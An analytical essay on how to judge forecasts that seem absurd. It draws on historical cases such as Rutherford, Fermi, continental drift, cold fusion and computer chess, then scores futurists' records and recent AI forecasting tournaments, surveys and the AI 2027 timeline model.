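In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine". He had a good reason, because physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and speeding up the protons took much more energy than the reactions released (American Nuclear Society, *80 years ago, Leo Szilard envisioned neutron chain reaction*).

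Leo Szilard took Rutherford's remark as a challenge. He thought of using neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow neutron can get in. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself and grow. Enrico Fermi demonstrated a self-sustaining reaction in uranium nine years after the remark (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

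Physicists in 1934 could still have reasonably doubted Szilard's actual plan. The main example in his patent application that year would not have worked. It relied on carbon and beryllium exchanging neutrons, some in bound pairs that nobody had observed. He had no evidence that any element would behave as he needed, and nobody knew until the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei could split. A sceptic would have been right to say that this design would fail, but wrong to say that nobody would ever release atomic energy.

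Fermi gave his 10% estimate for a chain reaction only under questioning. His first answer to the physicist Isidor Rabi was "Nuts!", and he then explained that he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility. When he gave the figure, Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, asks what physical argument Fermi could have had and suggests that the idea may just have felt crazy to him. Some of Fermi's defenders suggest that he may have reasoned that the Earth would already have exploded if such reactions were possible. The essay responds that engineers can deliberately arrange atoms to make them split.

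This is a fair reply to the defenders, but the story is weaker evidence against Fermi than it looks. A 10% forecast can be right even if the event happens, and we would need a large set of Fermi's forecasts to judge his accuracy. The clearer failure was his choice of words, since few people who hear "Nuts!" would guess that the speaker means a 10% chance.

### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists still rejected the idea for about half a century, especially in the United States. One complained in the 1920s that accepting it would mean forgetting everything the profession had learned in 70 years and starting again.

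Their best objection was that nothing could push a continent through solid ocean floor. Wegener had suggested forces arising from the Earth's rotation and the tides, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these were far too weak. But his calculation did not rule out some other cause. In the 1960s researchers found magnetic stripes in the sea floor, which showed that new floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Continents ride on huge plates that carry the sea floor as well, so they do not have to push through it.

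Wegener's critics had reason for some doubt while he lacked a working mechanism. But they gave too little weight to the rocks and fossils, which were evidence that the continents had moved, whatever the cause. A forecaster who cannot explain how something would happen is in a weaker position than Wegener was, because a future event has left no traces to examine.

### Perpetual motion and cold fusion

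In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, so the Academy was relying on what it knew about friction and simple machines, and on a long record of failure. These were already good reasons to expect new designs to fail. Conservation of energy is a much stronger reason because it covers every possible machine, so a physicist can now reject a blueprint without finding the specific flaw in it.

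The case against cold fusion was less clear-cut. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that passing an electric current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode, had produced more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They attributed the heat to the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion normally requires temperatures of many millions of degrees.

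Physicists knew from measurements of deuterium fusion that each watt of heat should come with roughly a trillion neutrons per second. That much radiation would have killed anyone working beside the apparatus, but both chemists were in good health. Supporters replied that fusion inside palladium might follow an unknown path that released few neutrons. No law of physics completely ruled this out, but it would have required several surprises at once.

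The apparatus was cheap and fitted on a bench, so laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment within weeks. Most found no extra heat, and those that reported some could not produce it reliably. The doubters could point to a specific prediction that had failed. They could also test the claim itself before the end of the year, and many took it seriously enough to try.

### Computers and chess

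In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such forecasts were nonsense. In a 1965 report he compared the field to alchemy and argued that researchers kept having quick successes with simple problems and then stalling. He saw no reason to expect the early successes to lead to steady progress.

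Dreyfus was right about the dates. No computer was world chess champion by 1968, and none could do all human work by 1985. He had looked at what the programs could do and how fast they were improving, which was better evidence than the researchers' enthusiasm.

Dreyfus was less successful in explaining what held the chess programs back. He argued that strong players see at once which part of the board matters, without counting out thousands of moves. A program that had to count would be overwhelmed because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. In 1967 MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat Dreyfus himself. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions per second. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of the 1960s, but his explanation of their weakness implied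 that counting would not be enough. He was probably right that Deep Blue did not see the board as Kasparov did, but it could win without doing so.

Rutherford and Dreyfus each found a real obstacle to one approach but paid too little attention to others. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on this mistake, explains that a technology fails only if every way of achieving it fails. A critic of the Wright brothers could have shown that their machine would never fly like a bird, but people now fly with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets, none of which work like a bird's wing.

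### Larger neural networks

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that their language models predicted text steadily better as the network size, the amount of training text and the computing power increased. The pattern held while computing power grew by a factor of millions. Critics doubted that it would last, or that better prediction of text would ever amount to reasoning. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, was "hitting a wall".

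So far the networks have kept improving, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that the pace has picked up in 2026. The people who expected a stall pointed to real faults, such as invented facts and clumsy reasoning, but had no argument that those faults would persist through every change in how developers built and trained the networks.

However, developers have also gained a great deal since 2024 by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and by letting models work at length before they answer. Someone who doubted in 2020 that size alone would be enough may have been right. This is hard to settle because developers kept improving other things while making models larger.

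*Technology Forecasting* describes the same pattern in computer hardware. Engineers could have shown that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but it would have been wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving, because transistors replaced the tubes. Each method levelled off, but the overall trend continued. The limits of one method therefore don't show that the overall trend will stall, though another method may not always turn up in time.

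### Counting the failures too

The complaint from Yudkowsky's reader applies to all these cases. People remember Rutherford's prediction because it was wrong, and writers who want to show that experts dismiss real breakthroughs tend to repeat the same few stories about him, Fermi and the Wright brothers. A determined search would find a handful of such stories whether experts were wrong 1% or 99% of the time, so they are poor evidence of how often experts are wrong. The remedy is to score a whole set of old predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

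Karnofsky describes an attempt to do this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to examine the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He picked them because they are known as the "Big Three", not because of anything they had forecast. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, ignored their stories, and graded hundreds of predictions as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Hard" predictions are those Arb judged well beyond the trends of their day or unusually detailed.

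| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong | Share of hard predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, but in 1964 he foresaw that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they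 would have conquered it.

Karnofsky called Asimov's record of predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's really bad. He concluded that thoughtful people are far from hopeless at making casual guesses about the distant future, and that recent forecasts of advanced AI, which took much more work, deserve to be taken seriously.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, got 4 out of 59, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon got 10%, the best score among those Luu could grade. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to grade.

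### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of people. Luu accepted that even if he marked Arb's three writers more strictly, they would still do significantly better than his futurists. He thought his futurists knew their subjects only at the level of party conversation and applied one or two big ideas, such as ever-accelerating growth, to everything.

Part of the difference between Karnofsky's and Luu's results comes from how predictions were marked. Karnofsky left out ambiguous cases and near misses, while Luu counts a near miss as a miss. Luu also disputed some of the predictions that Arb had marked right, including a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting, which he did not consider a prediction. Arb could also be too strict. A reader objected that Karnofsky's review had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel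 was much less than fifty years away, although people reached space in 1961.

Karnofsky and Luu also interpreted the same ratings differently. Volunteers had rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky added up all the ratings and reported that false and weakly false ones outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 averaged out to true rather than weakly true or lower. Luu's method is better for estimating what share of the predictions came true, because the volunteers skipped many questions and some predictions got more ratings than others. But he counted only the clearest successes, so he gave Kurzweil no credit for being partly right.

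In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The models' grades agreed with Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and were generally harsher. The test was small, but it suggests that a writer's score could depend a good deal on the grader.

Even perfect marking would not show how impressive a forecaster's score is. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of the bets he has reported, mostly by betting against people who expected something wild. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a large study that avoided such problems and found none. Old forecasts rarely stated the forecaster's confidence, and researchers usually have no simple method or ordinary person's guess to compare them with. Many old forecasts are also too vague to mark. In 1964 one group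 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions.

Overconfidence is easier to detect when forecasters say how sure they are. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, examined 100 predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. The successes included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90 to 95% to come true. Their forecast would have been much better if they had kept the same list but expected only about half of it to happen.

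### How often strange predictions came true

Arb's figures also allow a rough test of the heuristic. Across the three writers, excluding ambiguous cases, 40% of the hard predictions came true, compared with 45% of the others. So the fact that a prediction went well beyond the trends of its time was hardly any evidence against it. Someone who had given each hard prediction a 1% chance would have scored far worse than someone who said "I don't know".

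Who made the prediction mattered much more. Asimov and Clarke got 24 of their 45 hard predictions right, while Heinlein got 1 of 17. This supports Wei Dai's advice to ask how reliable a person's intuitions have been, although readers in 1964 had no such record to consult.

Luu's figures, however, support dismissing predictions that sound absurd. Kurzweil's few successes were mostly dull, such as the prediction that the economy would not collapse, which nobody would have called absurd. Nearly all his bold predictions failed, including one in 2001 that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

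A hard prediction doesn't necessarily sound absurd, and Arb's markers knew the outcomes, which may have affected which predictions they considered hard. Gavin Leech of Arb wrote that he very often smirked at an old claim, then realised it had come true under a different name. People forget how strange familiar things once sounded, so they may undercount the strange predictions that succeeded.

All the figures come from people who thought about the future for a living or for pleasure. The success rate for absurd claims in general, including those of cranks and swindlers, must be far lower. A reader who meets a strange forecast should therefore first ask what kind of person made it and how often similar forecasts have come true. That rate could reasonably be 5% or 40%, but it will seldom be as low as 1% for a serious forecaster who knows something about the subject.

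When a future might arrive should be judged separately from whether it is possible. Muehlhauser wrote in *Futurism's Track Record* that, from reading many old predictions and histories of invention, he had the impression that educated opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. He thought futurists do better on that question but tend to expect things too soon, and that nobody has been much good at predicting how a technology will change society or which products people will buy. He stressed that this was an impression and that a proper survey would be expensive. Early forecasts of computer chess fit his impression of futurists, since they were right about what would happen but nearly thirty years early. Forecasts can also be too late. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew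 in 1903.

### What the better doubters knew

The strongest reason for dismissing a forecast is a well-tested law that covers every way it could come true. *Technology Forecasting* gives the example of cryonics, which someone could refute by showing that all the important information in a brain disappears within minutes or hours of death, since no future doctor could restore what no longer exists. The chance that a particular cryonics company might go bankrupt is a much weaker objection, because another company could take over its patients.

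People can also draw the wrong conclusion about AI from correct mathematics. For many problems, as far as anyone knows, the computing needed in the worst case grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Some people infer that no machine could be much more capable than a person, and so that AI cannot be dangerous. But these results may not usefully limit what AI can do, because the worst case may almost never arise, a good approximation may be enough, and a small advantage can matter a great deal in a competition.

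The more ways there are to build something, the less it matters that one of them is blocked. Suppose there are five independent ways, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67%. If a critic proves that one of them is impossible, the chance falls only to 59%. An obstacle that blocked all five would matter far more. Rutherford's energy calculation would have been such an obstacle if every way of splitting a nucleus had required a fast charged particle.

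A quick test can give grounds for dismissing a claim when no known law rules it out, as it did with cold fusion. Claims about superhuman AI can't be tested quickly, but many of the steps leading to it can. A sceptic who thinks that AI systems will never manage some kind of work can name the task and wait for the next few models. If the systems do the work, the sceptic should ask whether the original reason for doubt was any good, rather than just name a harder task.

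Unfamiliarity is the weakest reason to dismiss a future. Nobody has found a law of nature that forbids machines more capable than people, so the feeling that such machines belong in science fiction is little evidence that they are impossible. The feeling may have a better basis, such as an engineer's knowledge of how often new systems fail outside the laboratory. That would be a good reason to expect delays, as Dreyfus correctly did.

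The same standard applies to people who are alarmed about AI and find reassurance absurd, such as those who think it ridiculous that humans could control anything smarter than themselves. They may be right, but they need an argument that covers every proposed method of control, not just the one they can most easily imagine failing. Predictions of doom have no better record than cheerful ones. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s regardless of what anyone did. This did not happen, and he later extended the prediction to include the 1980s.

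Being laughed at does not make a forecaster more likely to be right, either. Carl Sagan pointed out that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Someone who finds a forecast about AI absurd can estimate its probability, as Rabi made Fermi do.

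## How forecasts of AI have fared

Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of people to estimate the probability of various AI developments, and enough time has passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened. Some forecasters expected little from AI and others expected an upheaval, so the results test both intuitions.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions such as who will win a foreign election.

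Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers later merged these into mixed teams and, at the end, showed each team what the others had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to write down their reasons. Everyone estimated the chance of human extinction and of smaller catastrophes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions.

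The table gives some of their long-range forecasts. In the rows about AI and growth, the experts are specialists in AI.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year before 2100 | 25% | 2–3% |
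| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2046 | 2060 |

The superforecasters were much less worried than the other group about AI, but both groups gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. The distant past gives some idea of how often natural disasters happen, but it offers no similar guide to AI.

These experts may not be typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Experts willing to spend many evenings debating existential risks may have been unusually open to the idea of such risks beforehand.

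Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the format may affect them less, but nobody checked this during the tournament. Because both groups answered in the same format, the difference between them is more informative than either group's number.

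### What the scores showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
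|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By Bayes' rule, the olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one. The later results add much less than the first, because fast progress in general would raise all four scores together. Multiplying the ratios for all four results, which gives about 65 to one, therefore overstates the evidence. The results still favour the experts on AI, but four related questions are not enough to establish by how much.

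Forecasts of green technology were wrong in the other direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

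In all these cases the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, whether or not it is about to advance quickly. If so, the AI experts' better scores are weaker evidence of insight than they appear.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

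This fits the older research on experts and formulas, though the choice of questions favored the rules because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that did well on the whole set might still have failed to predict the olympiad result, and there is no trend line for the chance that AI will kill everyone.

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. A bystander who followed Wei Dai's advice to weight each side's intuitions by their reliability would have no reason from these scores to favour either side.

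Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. If two people make roughly the same predictions for 2025, what happens by then cannot show which of them is right about 2100. Months of argument also did not bring the more and less worried participants into agreement.

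The superforecasters' greater surprise at AI progress is a reason to raise their low estimates of risk only if those estimates depended on slow progress. A forecaster who expected rapid progress and trusted people to control the result has learned little from the olympiad.

More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

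### A survey of more alarmed forecasters

The tournament's superforecasters mostly expected little danger from AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people who were much more alarmed. It recruited them through its newsletter and social media to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

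Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with the results. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and scores on the other tests are the percentage of tasks completed.

| Test | Task | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
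| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts for a year of rapid change. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on every test. The respondents had some help, because AI Digest updated the starting scores after OpenAI announced o3, which had already reached 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Their largest error was underestimating scores on Cybench. Some thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores in hacking, and others said the test was hard without checking how fast scores were rising. A few people carelessly forecast RE-Bench scores higher than the test appears to allow.

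Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for events outside the tests. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but they reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

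Forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. People alarmed about AI may spend a lot of time with others who feel the same way, and so misjudge how the rest of the country feels.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Many of those who doubted it would raise the last one argued that models would not help experts invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But like Rutherford, they underestimated another route. A model could also meet OpenAI's rule by giving enough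 help to someone with only basic training.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who did slightly better by a margin that could easily be chance. People with very different timelines can agree about next year's test scores if they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress and put AGI at around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how far benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

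### The expert panel

Questioning the same people repeatedly can show how they change their minds, which a single survey cannot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that has done this since June 2025. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and the organisers pay more for accurate forecasts.

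In the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

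These changes are small for a period in which AI overtook, or nearly overtook, some of the panel's other forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, however. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together already solved three, so the jump was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

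AI came close to another forecast in less than three weeks. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so the figure had already risen by more than four-fifths of the expected increase.

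The panel's organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039. The overall chances are therefore 40% by 2050 and about 20% by 2039.

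### Votes and probabilities

One of the panel's best-known results came from a badly framed question. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match for events. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the experts' probabilities for the scenarios.

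Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may mean that the candidate is almost certain to win. Or suppose a panellist thinks there is a 51% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance that it will be so slow that nobody does. The panellist could reasonably predict that "rapid" will get 100% of the vote, which is the most likely result, or 51%, which is the average over both possibilities. The organisers accepted the point and corrected their description in December 2025.

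The critics also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The question offered no scenario with less progress. One of the organisers replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so "slow" covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This is a fair answer to the charge that the question left out some futures, but calling that much progress "slow" may still have affected people's sense of what was normal.

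For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median estimate was 60%. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

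An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, arrived in November 2026. The median expert had thought a solution by the end of 2040 more likely than not, at 60%, but probably did not expect one so soon. If the chance is the same every year, a 60% forecast implies only about a 7% chance in the first 14 months. An 81% forecast implies about 12%, and a 30% forecast about 3%, so the early proof favours the more optimistic expert by about four to one. The proof is useful evidence about AI and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could do every office job.

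### A model and its authors

Most of these forecasters could use any method they liked. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, publishes the output of an explicit model and says how far the modelers' own views differ from it. *AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI. The group's model estimates when companies will reach several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

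The group's earlier method extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Critics questioned its assumptions about what task length would be enough for an automated coder, and about whether each doubling of that length would take less time than the one before. The second assumption can largely determine the result.

| Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes five months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
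|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 40 | 200 months | 49 months |

In the last column, the doublings take at most 50 months in total, however many are needed. The forecast date then depends little on how good an automated coder has to be or how far today's AI is from that standard, so a forecaster who feels that progress will speed up in this way has largely decided the date before looking at the measurements.

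The AI Futures Project accepted that these were serious weaknesses. In 2026 it began giving the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. In a simplified version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The same formula gives 33 months if uplift today is only 1.2, the higher of the two results in METR's follow-up experiment, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff.

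The survey figure is the programmers' own estimate of their speed, and METR's 2025 trial found that such estimates can be wrong even about whether AI helps. Kokotajlo allowed for this by using a lower number. He also used a slower doubling time than the survey implied, partly because two researchers he respects felt that progress was slower. So the model's inputs contain a good deal of intuition. But a critic can change one input to the model and see how much difference it makes, which isn't possible with an unexplained date.

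Eli Lifland sets his own dates later than the forecasting model's to allow for mistakes nobody has found and for the possibility that a shortage of training data will slow progress. He did the same with an earlier model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone. His own median was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

A third author thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. The formula for arguments that may be mistaken could justify this. Someone who thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and would otherwise give 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035, should get almost exactly his figures.

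Kokotajlo's own forecast stayed close to the model's. He had calibrated the model in three ways, using uplift, revenue and METR's task lengths, and all three gave nearly the same date, as did a comparison of events with *AI 2027*. This made him somewhat more confident. But he had supplied the estimates for all three calibrations, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. If the same intuition influenced all the estimates, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the three results were independent.

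The group also grades its scenario, estimating that AI has progressed at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario's worst numerical error was to predict much more public concern about AI than there has been, a mistake AI Digest's respondents also made. The scenario also has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

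Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the users of the forecasting site Metaculus also moved to later dates in 2025. In one collection of repeated forecasts, everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates, although their definitions of AGI varied. The AI Futures Project's next update moved its dates earlier again, but only slightly.

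Changing direction does not show that these people were careless. Someone who can already tell that they will expect AGI sooner next year should expect it sooner now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. But a dozen simultaneous revisions are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence, since the forecasters were mostly reacting to the same new models.

The group's dates also shouldn't be compared directly with the expert panel's 2050. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, while the panel had to allow for delays of every kind. Their definitions differ too. The gap between the dates therefore reflects both a real disagreement about AI and differences in the questions being answered.

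### Would full automation make growth explode?

The disagreement is just as wide about what very capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected it to grow by about 2.5% a year, somewhat more than the 2% or less in typical official and private forecasts. The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, so an expected stall in AI does not explain the growth forecasts.

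Respondents also forecast growth assuming rapid progress, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. Experts expected growth of only about 4% a year, and economists 3.5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

Some economic models give far higher figures. Karger and colleagues cite Anton Korinek's model, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Over 25 years, an economy growing at 4% a year becomes 2.7 times as large, and one growing at 15% a year becomes 33 times as large.

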